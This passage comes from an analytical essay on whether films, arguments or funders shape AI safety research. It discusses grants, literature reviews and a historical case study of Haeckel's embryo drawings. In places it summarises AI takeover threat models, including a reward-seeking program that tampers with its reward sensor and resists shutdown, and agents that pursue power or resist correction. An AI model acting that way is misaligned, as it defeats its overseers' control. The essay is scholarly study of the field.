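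The comparison also favours one threat model, the scenario that skluug attributes to Yudkowsky and Bostrom, in which a single system quickly becomes capable enough to endanger humanity. Other researchers consider different failures more likely. A cigarette company, whose products harm people over decades, better matches a gradual loss of control.

Avoiding comparisons to *Terminator* can also distort the research. Dylan Matthews of Vox wrote an article about two scenarios by the safety researcher Paul Christiano, with a headline describing a disaster unlike the Terminator but "creepier". In one scenario AI systems seek influence, which Matthews took to mean persuading people. As skluug recounts, Christiano replied that he had meant influence over resources in general, including control of the military, and that this scenario was in fact more like *Terminator*. Christiano couldn't tell whether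 the misunderstanding had led to the article's theme or the other way around.

### What a sound argument can owe to fiction

Instrumental convergence, like Good's paragraph on the intelligence explosion, may have gained supporters because they already knew the stories, even if it is entirely correct. Its defenders also teach it through scenes of their own, such as the paperclip maximiser and Russell's cancer researcher. Russell, who bars the Terminator from his interviews, worked with the Future of Life Institute in 2017 to make *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of tiny armed drones hunt down student protesters and congressmen. He evidently believes a frightening film can help an argument if it shows the right danger.

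If Thorstad is right that there is a gap between the claim that power would be useful to a machine and the claim that the machine would take it whatever the consequences, people who have seen many takeover films may not notice it. The researchers who most influence the agenda may still do so. Tarsney sets out the missing premises himself, and a researcher who sees the gap may take it as a good reason to study how real systems behave.

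The two sides disagree partly about which way popular images influence research. Scholars who think these images steer research expect the image of an AI takeover to attract people and money to takeover research, while those who hold this view think it drives them away.

Images that put researchers off can also change a field without shrinking it. Scientists may avoid a topic or rename it, as some did when nanotechnology became associated with "grey goo", an imagined mass of self-copying machines that consumes the planet. Those who don't mind ridicule, or have no academic reputation to lose, are more likely to stay. If the same film draws in ten students and puts off ten professors, the number of researchers stays the same, but the field becomes younger and less academic, and its members may choose different problems.

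## The view that funders, methods and institutions set the agenda

On the third view, practical needs determine what safety researchers study. Researchers need a salary, a supervisor and publishable results, so they work on problems that somebody will pay for, that reviewers will accept and that they can measure with existing tools. Anyone who knows these constraints could predict the agenda fairly well without knowing which films the researchers watched or which arguments convinced them.

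A doctoral student can put wrong labels on some photographs and measure how much worse an image classifier trained on them becomes. The student soon has a result to compare with other people's and can write a paper. Another student may want to know whether a machine far more intelligent than humans would let us switch it off. There is no such machine to test, and a computer science conference may not want a philosophical essay about one. If most students choose the first project, these practical differences are enough to explain why, without appealing to the influence of films.

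People who hold this view can accept that images affect newspapers and voters. The view is weakened only if funders themselves acted on an image, because the image would then influence research through their grants. Testing the view therefore requires looking at why funders made their grants as well as what they funded.

### How a community keeps its subject going

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) gives an institutional account of the field. It describes an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Many of the community's ideas come from the effective altruism movement and from longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. The paper examines four kinds of activity: web forums and careers advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions.

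The argument for this view begins with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and starts following debates about AI on online forums. The student then takes a job at a company that builds language models and spends evenings reading safety papers on the same forums. The student never sits down to choose a research agenda. Friends, reading and career advice all come from the same circle, which already has one.

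Training programmes now do some of this work formally. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, directs newcomers to MATS and SPAR, which pair them with mentors for a first research project. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, a machine-generated page, reports that MATS has more than 100 scholars a year and that 78% of its alumni work on alignment. Even if those figures are right, most applicants presumably wanted to work on alignment anyway, so a mentor probably has more influence over which problem they start with than over whether they enter the field. *Math for AI safety* advises mathematicians to "pick a problem whose language already feels like home", which puts familiar methods ahead of the danger a problem addresses.

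A funder can use a prize to choose which question researchers work on while leaving the answer open. In 2022 the Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that would inform its assumptions about the future of AI. FTX went bankrupt while the contest was open. Beckstead added a note to *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* saying that the prizes would very probably never be paid, and suggested that entrants save their work for a contest at Open Philanthropy, another grantmaker.

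Open Philanthropy's contest drew 135 submissions, and first prizes were worth $50,000 each. According to Schukraft (2023), the funder wanted new considerations that might change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how much catastrophic risk it posed. Entrants could argue that the funder was completely wrong, but only on the questions it had chosen, which excluded ideas about other problems, such as faulty benefits software.

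Ahmed and colleagues set out to describe one community in depth and left out the parallel AI ethics community, so they have no comparison group. Their account also explains how a concern lasts better than it explains how one begins. The hypothetical student reads Bostrom before encountering any employer or funder, and perhaps Bostrom's arguments keep the student interested. A scholar of sociotechnical imaginaries could argue just as plausibly that the forums and fellowships maintain a shared vision of the future. Both interpretations are consistent with what Ahmed and colleagues report about the forums.

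The community's distance from universities probably makes funders more important. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, which avoided academia's drawbacks but perhaps lost some of its strengths. When a grant ends, someone at a small non-profit may have to find another job, while a professor with a permanent post can keep working on an unfashionable problem.

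### The first large grants

AI safety research had hardly any funding until the mid-2010s. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a forum post based on one author's hand-built table of 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, records almost no grants before 2014.

In January 2015 Elon Musk pledged $10 million for a research programme that the Future of Life Institute would run. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Musk advised, announced that most of the money would go to technical research and the rest to fields such as law and economics (CSER, 2015). Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, reports that nearly 300 teams applied. The institute chose 37 to share about $7 million from Musk and Open Philanthropy.

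Kumar describes eight of the projects. Three were about AI systems that learn what people want by watching them. Others dealt with systems that explain their decisions, the economic effects of AI and human control over weapons. Only one, at MIRI, explicitly concerned superintelligent systems. Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015) reports that the largest award was $1.5 million, for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre that would study the long-term effects of AI and develop policies.

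*Terminator Genisys* opened in the same week, and the organisers felt they had to mention it. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said the danger of the Terminator scenario was not that it would happen but that it "distracts from the real issues posed by future AI". Journalists were more willing to use the scenario, and Inside Philanthropy's *$10 Million Isn't Much to Fight Humanity's "Biggest Existential Threat"* opened with a joke about computers that wake up and destroy humanity.

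Musk's stated reason for committing the money fits the institutional view. He said he agreed with the leading AI researchers who had signed an open letter calling for work on safety. But Inside Philanthropy also reports that he had called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" the year before, so the letter may explain why he paid in January 2015 but not why he was already worried. His worry could have come from Bostrom, a film, or conversations with people who built AI, and the announcements don't show which.

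Open Philanthropy added about $1.2 million. Its staff worked closely with the institute while proposals were coming in, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*. This seems to have affected the funder as well as the applicants. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* reported that the institute had helped win over Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, which prompted a grant for Stuart Russell's new centre at Berkeley. *A genealogy of AI safety* puts that grant at $5.6 million over two years.

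### Why Open Philanthropy entered the field

In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky gave his reasons for funding work on AI risk. Open Philanthropy judged causes by how important they were, how much others neglected them and whether a donor could make progress on them. Karnofsky thought there was at least a 10% chance that "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, would arrive within 20 years, and few funders were preparing for it.

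Karnofsky described two ways AI could cause a global catastrophe. Terrorists or authoritarian governments might misuse it, or a very capable system might pursue the wrong goal. His example of the second was a program trained to maximise a reward, such as the score in a video game. If the program became good enough at learning and could act outside the game, it might tamper with the sensor that reports the reward and then avoid being shut down for as long as possible. This is the instrumental convergence argument applied to a game score. Karnofsky didn't think such a disaster very likely, since he expected people to take precautions, but he thought the stakes made even a modest probability important.

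He gave lower priority to unemployment and inequality caused by automation. He reasoned that they would probably develop gradually, leaving time to respond, and that they were less extreme and somewhat less neglected. A donor who had never seen a film about an AI takeover could have reached the same ranking for these reasons, though someone who believes that images steer research might still attribute his preference for sudden disasters to such scenes. The gradual risk he was discussing was also economic, so we can infer little from his ranking about how he would have treated a gradual loss of control.

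The passage on tractability is the best evidence for the institutional view. Karnofsky had long considered the cause important and neglected, but he mainly doubted that anyone could do useful work on a technology that might be decades away and look nothing like current systems. He made it a major funding priority only after he changed his mind, partly because he came to think that transformative AI might arrive sooner, and partly because, in conversations about open technical problems, he found work that researchers could start immediately. He later added a link to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which set out several such problems.

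Karnofsky's reasons are arguments, however, so people who think that arguments set the agenda can also cite him. Like them, he was irritated by popular images, and he believed that efforts to publicise the risk had contributed to inaccurate media portrayals, which might lead to premature regulation. His account supports a combination of the two views, in which donors become interested because of an argument but give money because they have a list of feasible projects.

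This view also attributes the agenda to the decisions of very few people. Karnofsky (2016), in *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence*, explains that Open Philanthropy had deliberately designed its process to give major weight to the judgement of individual leaders and programme officers. This matters for the steering view because an image would need to influence only a handful of people to move a great deal of money, and that influence would be very difficult to find without interviewing them.

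### Which funders mention a takeover

Among the larger funders, the Future Fund came closest to describing a popular image of AI. It worried that AI systems might acquire undesirable objectives and pursue power, leaving people with little or no influence over the future, and that some people might use advanced AI to gain massive power for themselves. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, mostly funds work on reducing existential risk from AI, and Tallinn's priorities include off-switches and speed limits on development. Karnofsky's reward-seeking program, which resists shutdown, belongs in the same group.

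Other funders describe the problem more broadly. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* named misuse, accidents and harmful societal effects. The OpenAI Foundation, a newer donor, lists biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of models and AI's effect on young people. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, is interested in misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them.

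Some important donors, particularly those close to effective altruism, do give loss of control as a reason for their funding. They describe it abstractly, in terms of goals and power, without mentioning robots, and the Future Fund's wording would fit a loss of control that took decades as well as one that took days. Grant pages are weak evidence of whether films influenced donors, because a donor first frightened by *Colossus* would have good reason to leave that out.

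### What the money buys

Safety funders have recently spent heavily on measurement. In *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, 22tom (2024) spent a few hours going through Open Philanthropy's grant database and found $28 million in technical safety grants made in 2024 by late October. About $19 million, or 68%, went to evaluations and benchmarks, which test what models can do or how they behave. The remaining $9 million went to interpretability, robustness, value alignment and other areas. Technical funding had fallen since peaking in 2022.

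The 68% figure comes from a quick classification of part of a year by one person, 22tom. Longterm Wiki gives the same percentage alongside a total of about $50 million for 2024, which suggests that somebody attached it to a larger sum. The share for the whole year could have been different.

The figure fits the institutional view because evaluations produce results that a funder can inspect. Funders can expect a team to deliver a benchmark it has promised, but they may wait a decade and get nothing from a team that promises to solve alignment. But evaluation is a method that researchers can apply to almost any danger. One evaluation could test whether a model gives worse medical advice to women, and another whether it hides its intentions from an overseer. We therefore can't infer from the 68% of the money that went to evaluations how much went to those inspired by a takeover scenario.

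In 2025 Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving that November) announced a $40 million call for technical safety proposals. The call covered eight research areas according to Longterm Wiki and 21 according to other descriptions, perhaps because they group the areas differently. Applicants had considerable choice either way, but they chose from a list that Open Philanthropy had drawn up.

Such a list matters because Coefficient Giving is the largest private funder of AI safety. It gave about $400 million in 226 public grants in 2025. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, accounted for about $60 million, SFF for $35 million and Macroscopic for $30 million. The total was roughly $550 million, nearly three-quarters of it from Coefficient Giving. Estimates for 2026 add up to about $1.8 billion, including $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, $350 million from Longview and $250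 million from the OpenAI Foundation. Several of these figures are guesses from public information, and some money is probably counted twice when one funder gives through another. The figures also date from the middle of the year, before funders had much time to change their priorities in response to that summer's incidents.

A research group may depend on only a few funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters of the institute, including Coefficient Giving, SFF and a fund backed by the large AI companies. FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, working on robustness, deception and formal arguments that a system is safe, and to train at least 20 fellows a year. The same grants thus pay for research and for training people who may later apply to the same donors.

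Government funding has made AI safety research less dependent on private donors. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts about $764 million in individual grants since the field began, excluding donors' overall totals to avoid double counting. It attributes $159 million to Britain's AI Security Institute and $74 million to ARIA, a British agency for ambitious research. It estimates that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, but this seems hard to reconcile with the large private totals for 2025, and the table probably misses many private grants. The figures do show that researchers who dislike effective altruism now have other places to apply for funding.

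### What safety papers are about

If researchers choose problems they can measure, safety papers should mostly deal with existing systems. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reports that they do. The paper examined whether the field was as preoccupied with existential risk as public debate suggested.

They searched two databases of academic publications for papers with a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word connected with some stage in a system's life, such as "design" or "train". This produced 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by following references, starting from 11 influential papers. They then screened titles, abstracts and finally full texts, dropping papers that weren't mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive or concerned only one narrow application. This left 383 papers.

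They sorted the 383 papers into eight types of risk, given here from most papers to fewest:

| Type of risk | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | Corrupted or mislabelled data cause errors |
| Lack of monitoring | People can't see how a model reaches its decisions |
| System misspecification | Designers misunderstand what the system has to do |
| Lack of control enforcement | An agent's goals differ from human preferences |
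| Unsafe exploration | An agent breaks safety limits while learning |
| Adversarial attacks | Someone alters inputs or training data to cause failures |
| Non-stationary distributions | Conditions change after training |
| Undesirable behaviour | An agent rewrites its own code, tampers with its reward or resists correction |

The few papers that directly discuss existential risk are in the last and smallest group. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety continues a long tradition of engineering for reliability, as in aviation, and that associating the field mainly with extinction is misleading.

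Their method favoured this conclusion. "Robust" is an everyday word in statistics, where it describes any technique that still works when some of the data are bad. People who study noise and outliers can hardly avoid the word, so the database search was bound to find their papers. The search had no matching term for the other end of the table, such as "existential", "shutdown" or "takeover". It could find a paper about machines seizing power only if the title, abstract or keywords contained one of the three chosen stems. Snowballing could pick up some of the papers the search missed, but it supplied only 117 candidates. Requiring a safety motive will have removed some ordinary statistics papers without adding any at the other end.

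The search date also matters, because Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh finished searching on 1 November 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, and peer review takes months. They also left out online forums, and included preprints (papers posted before peer review) only when they came up in the snowballing. The community that Ahmed and colleagues describe does much of its thinking in forums and preprints. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge all this and call the forums central to the discussion in some communities.

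Another difficulty is that the smallest group contains only part of the research that a takeover scenario might have inspired. Papers on agents whose goals don't match human preferences count as "lack of control enforcement", as do papers on mesa-optimisation, in which a training process produces a system with objectives of its own. Both subjects are central to the argument that AI could take over.

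The review's remaining evidence is still useful because it shows that many people who publish peer-reviewed work on AI safety are dealing with bad data and opaque models, a focus that can be explained without reference to films. A critic who thinks images steer research can reply that the accusation concerns a smaller community with its own donors and forums, which the review mostly didn't cover.

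### Counting safety against ethics

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) covers a later period, from 2020 to 2025. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant matches. Of the 6,442 papers left, 44.6% matched only safety keywords, 45.9% only ethics keywords and 9.5% both.

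The near-equal counts of safety and ethics papers are evidence against the view that talk of extinction has pushed research on present harms off the agenda, but weaker evidence than they seem. Two of the twelve conferences specialise in ethics and fairness, which raises the ethics count, and the study leaves out preprints. "Safety" here also includes ordinary robustness, so we can't tell how many of the 2,874 safety papers concern loss of control. We also can't tell from the counts how much larger the ethics literature would have been without the competition.

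Roytburg and Miller mainly studied who works with whom. They found that 83.1% of collaborations linked authors in the same category, and that 5% of papers provided more than 85% of the connections between the two sides. This separation seems to reflect the influence of institutions, since people with different conferences and funders seldom meet, but people who disagree about which dangers matter would also choose different co-authors. The separation is also incomplete, as about half of authors with at least two papers in the collection had a record that mixed safety and ethics terms.

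Researchers can also count safety papers by institution. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) builds part of its safety collection from the work of selected individual authors and 35 laboratories, including Anthropic, DeepMind and the Center on Long-Term Risk. This method finds safety work that a keyword search would miss, but it assumes that the chosen organisations represent the field. A robustness paper from an unlisted university might appear in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review but not in this collection. The share of safety research devoted to catastrophe depends heavily on which collection one uses to define the field.

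Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, announces a "bibliometric baseline" for alignment, but it concerns how researchers support their claims, not which topics they choose. In a pilot, Navaie alone coded ten papers. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and none cited an independent check of its central claim. Navaie argues that independent verification can't be common in the field, but with so few papers, the 95% confidence interval for the share citing such a check runs up to 27.8%.

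The pilot does show how researchers divide up their subject. Navaie drew papers from four areas, each a kind of method: training models on human feedback, looking for dangerous behaviour before release, interpreting models' internal workings, and robustness. It isn't obvious where most of the ten papers would have gone if the sample had been organised by scenario, under headings such as takeover, misuse and gradual loss of control.

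### Do papers follow money?

*A genealogy of AI safety* suggests that funding often fails to explain which topics grow, contrary to the simplest version of the institutional view, in which a topic grows when someone funds it. The paper compares grants with papers on arXiv, the main preprint server for AI research. Papers on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations inside a neural network, rose from roughly 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025. Yet the paper identifies only about $1 million in grants specifically for interpretability, and calculates that interpretability received 37 times as much scientific attention as would be expected from that sum.

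Part of the mismatch comes from the labels. The largest category of grants in the table, at $326.1 million, is "field-building", which covers fellowships, funds and similar infrastructure, but a fellow on such a grant may well spend a year writing about interpretability. Companies also pay their own researchers, and salaries at Anthropic, for example, don't appear in grant databases. The arXiv counts also depend on the search terms, so the difference of 37 is only approximate.

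Usefulness to companies may explain the popularity of some topics better than grants do. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to give the kind people prefer. RLHF began as safety research. According to the same post, there were 25 papers on it in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, by which time it had become a standard way to build commercial chatbots. Philanthropy helped to start this work but could not have produced growth on that scale.

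*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) turns this into advice for donors. It sorts companies' published safety work by approach and considers which approaches they have an incentive to pursue, so that governments and philanthropists can see what may need outside support. It suggests that funders should often back "moonshots", projects that will probably fail but would matter enormously if they worked. A donor who follows this advice chooses topics by looking for gaps. Some of these topics might remind outsiders of science fiction, even though they were chosen because no company wanted to pay for them.

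Companies may also influence what counts as a safety problem. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) treats corporate statements about safety as expressions of power. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, quoted in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), go further and argue that the "power, wealth, and ideology" of a small group of industrialists appears to limit what computer scientists can publish. If they are right, the missing research would be on the industry itself, and better pictures of AI in newspapers would not restore it.

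The decline of agent foundations supports the institutional view. This field, which was MIRI's speciality, is the mathematical study of idealised agents, independent of how anyone might build them. It was probably the research closest to the classic takeover argument. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, donors lost interest once language models gave researchers something to experiment on, and in 2024 MIRI moved from technical research to communications and policy. Work on strategy and foundations fell from 67% of recorded events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026. The early figure represents only six events out of nine, and the record of recent events is much more thorough, so only the direction of the change is reliable. The popular image of a takeover hardly changed in those years, but the technology that researchers could study did.

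This counts against the idea that the image alone determines researchers' methods, but the image may still affect what they use those methods to look for.

### Where the three views part

All three views can accommodate the fact that some donors worry about losing control of AI and that researchers take their money. They lead to different expectations about cases that somebody could actually examine:

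| Question | If images steer research | If arguments set the agenda | If funders and methods decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the first large donors take up AI risk? | Familiar stories had made a takeover easy to imagine | An argument persuaded them | Trusted people endorsed the field and had projects ready |
| What do researchers do when a major donor disappears? | They look for another donor with the same picture of the future | They keep the problem and look for money elsewhere | They move to problems that the remaining donors support |
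| What happens when a popular film appears but budgets and tools stay the same? | More people propose work on its scenario | Some academics avoid the subject, but the problems stay the same | Very little |
| Do funders with similar budgets but different visions support different research? | Yes | Only if they also accept different arguments | Not much, if they have the same applicants and tools |
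| What do researchers do with a powerful new method? | They apply it to the familiar scenario | They test the doubtful premises of the argument | They study whatever it measures best |

Historians could answer the question about donors from letters, grant memos and interviews, if they do the interviews before memories fade. To study a film's effect, researchers could compare fellowship applications before and after its release, using countries where it opened later as a control. Comparing funders would require their rejected proposals as well as their grants, because a funder can't support research that nobody proposes. To study a new method, researchers could read the first hundred papers that use it and record which danger each was meant to address.

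The collapse of FTX is close to a natural experiment on how losing a donor affects research. The FTX Future Fund gave at least $18.7 million to named AI safety projects between February and August 2022, and the money stopped that November for reasons unrelated to AI. A study could compare its grantees' changes of topic with those of researchers whom other donors continued to support. But OpenAI also released ChatGPT that November. Grantees who began testing language models in 2023 may have done so because they had lost the fund's support, or because there was now a much more interesting model to test.

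## How scientific pictures became entrenched: embryos, evolution and human origins

AI safety has had substantial funding for little more than a decade, too short a time to show whether a picture can tie a field to the same problems for generations. Biology and archaeology have older pictures, some of which publishers kept printing for a century after specialists first objected. Entrenchment means this persistence despite criticism. Historians have traced how it happened, and their work also tests an assumption behind the view that images steer research, that a picture everyone knows will affect researchers.

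### Specialists and their public

In the 1930s Ludwik Fleck, a Polish-Jewish microbiologist, developed a theory of how scientists' ideas depend on other people. He thought that nobody can observe anything without knowledge acquired from others. People who exchange ideas form a group he called a thought collective, and over time they develop a thought style, a shared way of seeing that makes some questions obvious and others meaningless. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ludwik Fleck*, a collective with a sophisticated thought style divides into an esoteric circle of specialists and an exoteric circle of people who follow the subject without helping to develop it, such as schoolteachers, engineers and interested readers.

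Fleck thought that ideas travel both from research to the public and back. People usually assume that they travel only outwards, from journal articles to handbooks and then to textbooks and popular books. *The Transformation Experiment of Frederick Griffith I*, a paper on the history of genetics, gives the example of early geneticists who drew on everyday law and custom when they thought of heredity as the passing of wealth from one person to another.

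The public also influences specialists by supporting them. Fleck believed that a field without outside support achieves little. He compared social pressure to wind, which always carries sand into the hollows, whereas a thrown stone may miss its target. His main example was the blood test for syphilis. For centuries people had believed that the disease corrupted the blood, and they wanted a test that would show it. August von Wassermann and his colleagues announced one in 1906. They were wrong about why it worked, but doctors relied on versions of it for decades. If Fleck was right, a popular idea kept researchers looking in the blood until they found something useful. National rivalry also played a part, since a Prussian official had urged Wassermann to pursue the work because French scientists were ahead.

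Fleck cited Ernst Haeckel's drawings of embryos as an example of the fictions that help a system of opinion to survive. Haeckel was a German zoologist who did more than anyone else to popularise Darwin's theory.

### Haeckel's embryos

Haeckel wanted to persuade the German public that humans and other animals have common ancestors. Fossils were scarce, so he relied on embryos, which look much more alike than the adults they become. But there were no good pictures for comparing embryos across species. Anatomists' atlases usually showed one species at a time, and the few plates with several species showed them at different sizes and from different angles. Most readers had no other way to see what Haeckel was talking about. Shapin (2016) remarks in *What do you mean by a lie?* that they might find a chick embryo in a breakfast egg, but mammals developed out of sight.

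The historian Nick Hopwood, in *Pictures of Evolution and Charges of Fraud* (2006), used letters and manuscripts to reconstruct how Haeckel made his pictures. For his *Natürliche Schöpfungsgeschichte* ("Natural History of Creation", 1868), Haeckel drew six embryos in pairs. One pair showed a dog and a human at four weeks, and the others showed a dog, a human, a turtle and a chick at a later stage. He drew them in the same size, position and style, and left out the yolk sac and other attachments that help distinguish species. He wrote that for two months even noblemen's embryos could hardly be told apart from those of dogs.

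Haeckel didn't say where the drawings came from, but in a private letter of January 1869 he explained that he had copied them partly from specimens and partly from all the published pictures he could find, combining these to show what was typical of each species. His critics assumed that each drawing had a single original and accused him of distorting it. Hopwood thinks the drawings pushed the limits of accepted practice but found no reason to suspect deception. *Common sense, scientific images, and the aesthetic mode of knowing* (2025) is harsher and argues that no other major figure took such liberties so consistently for the sake of a theory.

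Haeckel had no such defence for another set of illustrations in the same book. He had the printer use one woodblock three times, for the embryos of a dog, a chick and a turtle, and then told readers that they would not be able to see a difference. He did the same with the eggs of a human, an ape and a dog. Reusing the blocks made the comparisons worthless. Hopwood considers this reckless but doubts that Haeckel meant to deceive anyone, because a careful reader could spot the repetition from stray details in the print. Haeckel corrected it in the second edition, in 1870, and in 1891 finally called it "extremely rash foolishness".

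Haeckel kept the larger drawings and developed them into a grid. The 1870 edition had four species at two stages. The version that became famous, in his *Anthropogenie* (1874, translated as *The Evolution of Man*), had eight species, from fish to human, at three stages. The eight embryos in the top row look nearly identical, and each column shows one of them developing into a recognizable animal, such as a pig or a rabbit. Lining up the embryos this way requires assuming that different species pass through the same stages. The grid also had to be filled, and when Haeckel had no reliable specimen for a space, he sometimes drew what he thought the embryo must look like.

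Haeckel is known for recapitulation, the doctrine that an embryo rapidly repeats the evolutionary history of its species. The grid more obviously shows an older idea from the embryologist Karl Ernst von Baer, that vertebrate embryos start out similar and then diverge. Later authors could therefore reject recapitulation and keep the picture.

### Seven years without a scandal

Ludwig Rütimeyer, a zoologist in Basel, attacked Haeckel's pictures almost immediately. In late 1868 he wrote in an anthropological journal that Haeckel was "playing fast and loose with the public and with science". He had noticed the repeated woodblock and thought Haeckel had altered other people's drawings to suit his theory. The criticism had little effect for the next seven years. The book went through four more editions by 1874, the later ones with 2,500 copies each.

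Other experts had seen the problem. The Harvard zoologist Louis Agassiz, who rejected evolution, wrote "Atrocious" in the margin of his copy. Theodor Bischoff, the leading authority on mammalian embryos, told his colleague Carl von Siebold that Haeckel had drawn the human embryos rather freely. Von Siebold defended Haeckel and wrote to ask him for his sources. Michael Foster, who taught embryology at Cambridge, called the comparative plate "well worth studying" in *Nature*. Hopwood finds that the objectors were both expert in vertebrate embryology and hostile to Haeckel's kind of Darwinism. He can't say which mattered more, because he knows of no equally expert embryologist who shared Haeckel's views.

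Most of those who had doubts had reasons not to publish them. Haeckel attracted students to zoology and defended it against physiologists who thought it unscientific. A professor who attacked him in public would have helped opponents of the whole subject, over pictures that only exaggerated a similarity everyone accepted. Evidence of why people stayed silent is usually hard to find, but some of Haeckel's allies wrote to him. The anatomist Carl Gegenbaur, his closest colleague, praised the 1874 book but privately told him to change many of its woodcuts, though he did not object to the embryo grid.

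The scandal began in 1875 because the context of the pictures had changed. Chancellor Bismarck was campaigning against the Catholic Church, and in *Anthropogenie* Haeckel presented embryology as "heavy artillery" in the same struggle. He also insulted the work of the anatomist Wilhelm His, who was trying to explain the shapes of embryos by the mechanics of growing tissue. In a book for educated readers, His replied that some of Haeckel's figures were "in part highly unfaithful, in part nothing short of invented", and that Haeckel had forfeited the right to count as a serious researcher. Catholic writers soon quoted His, though they had little interest in tissue mechanics.

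Haeckel answered that his figures were schematic, like the diagrams every teacher draws on a blackboard, and that all diagrams leave out detail to make a point. This was a reasonable defence of a diagram, but it didn't answer Wilhelm His's complaint that Haeckel had used the drawings as proof of the similarity he had drawn into them.

The pictures survived partly because Haeckel could dismiss his critics as enemies of Darwinism, which many of them were. The clearest example came in 1908, when Arnold Brass, a lecturer for a Protestant league opposed to evolution, accused Haeckel of new forgeries and newspapers took up the story. Haeckel admitted that "perhaps 6 or 8 per cent" of his embryo pictures were forgeries in his critics' sense. Even so, a narrow majority of Germany's full professors of anatomy and zoology signed a declaration that mildly reproved him and condemned Brass and his league.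 Nearly all of these professors accepted evolution, and they feared outside interference in their science more than they disliked the drawings.

### How the grid got into textbooks

Hopwood's *Copying Pictures, Evidencing Evolution* (2016) traces the copies that made Haeckel's grid more familiar than his own books could have. German professors avoided the drawings for decades, but in the 1890s encyclopaedias printed them in editions of a quarter of a million copies. The most important copy was in the first volume of *Darwin and After Darwin* (1892) by George John Romanes, an evolutionary biologist in Britain. Romanes had the 1874 grid redrawn, and his book caused no scandal. Publishers readily got permission to reproduce his version, and new photographic printing methods made it easy to copy the whole page.

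American textbooks adopted the grid much earlier than German ones. American high schools taught more evolution, whereas the fights over Haeckel had more or less driven Darwinism out of German schools. American authors also knew less about the forgery charges, and they credited the picture to Romanes, so Haeckel's name did not appear with it. College textbooks began using the grid from about 1930. Some explained that Haeckel had been wrong about recapitulation and used his drawings to illustrate the point.

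In 1902 Richard Hesse published a grid of shark, snake, chick and human embryos that was more accurate than Haeckel's but, according to the University of Cambridge, much less successful. This may be because it looked less striking, or because Haeckel's was already in the books that other authors copied from. The second explanation would apply to almost any early picture, accurate or not.

By the late twentieth century many biologists had forgotten the objections to Haeckel's drawings. In 1977 the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould published a long book that revived interest in the relation between embryos and evolution, but he left out the drawings and mentioned His's accusation only in an endnote. When the embryologist Michael Richardson compared the drawings with real embryos in the 1990s, he did not know about the long history of the charges. He told the public in 1997 that the grid was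 turning out to be "one of the most famous fakes in biology".

Opponents of evolution used the story to claim that Darwin's theory rested on a fraud, though by then biologists had much better evidence for common descent. Some publishers removed the pictures under this pressure. The campaigners then posted the grid on their websites as an example of scientific dishonesty, which made it easier to find than ever.

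### What embryologists did instead

Embryologists spent the twentieth century doing almost the opposite of comparing species at matching stages, which suggests that a picture can fill textbooks without directing research. Wilhelm His had been working on new ways of slicing, drawing and modelling embryos for more than two years before Rütimeyer's review appeared. In the early 1880s he founded human embryology as a specialism on a "normal plate", a series of carefully selected human embryos in order of development. *Modelled Development*, a history of embryology at Göttingen, reports Hopwood's view that His considered human development too specific and complex to fit into a general argument about vertebrates.

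From 1897 Franz Keibel edited a series of such plates for other vertebrates. Each volume covered one species in detail, the equivalent of a single column in Haeckel's grid. Keibel was interested in how the timing of organ development differs between species. One embryo may have a more developed heart than another but less developed limbs, so the two can't simply be lined up in a row. Laboratories still use standard stages that derive from these plates.

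Other researchers turned embryology into an experimental science, and their work also owed little to the grid. They wanted to know what made an embryo develop. *The revolutionary developmental biology of Wilhelm His, Sr* explains that His had already looked for the answer inside the embryo, whereas Haeckel looked to its ancestors. Haeckel's research programme collapsed after the First World War, at about the time American publishers were adopting his picture. The picture spread for another half-century, while most embryologists ignored the questions it was supposed to answer.

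Haeckel's grid probably had some influence on research even then. Specialists developed their visual standards partly in reaction to Haeckel, and his plates were Wilhelm His's best example of how not to draw an embryo. But His's methods were older than the quarrel, so the grid probably affected how strongly he insisted on exact measurement more than what he chose to study.

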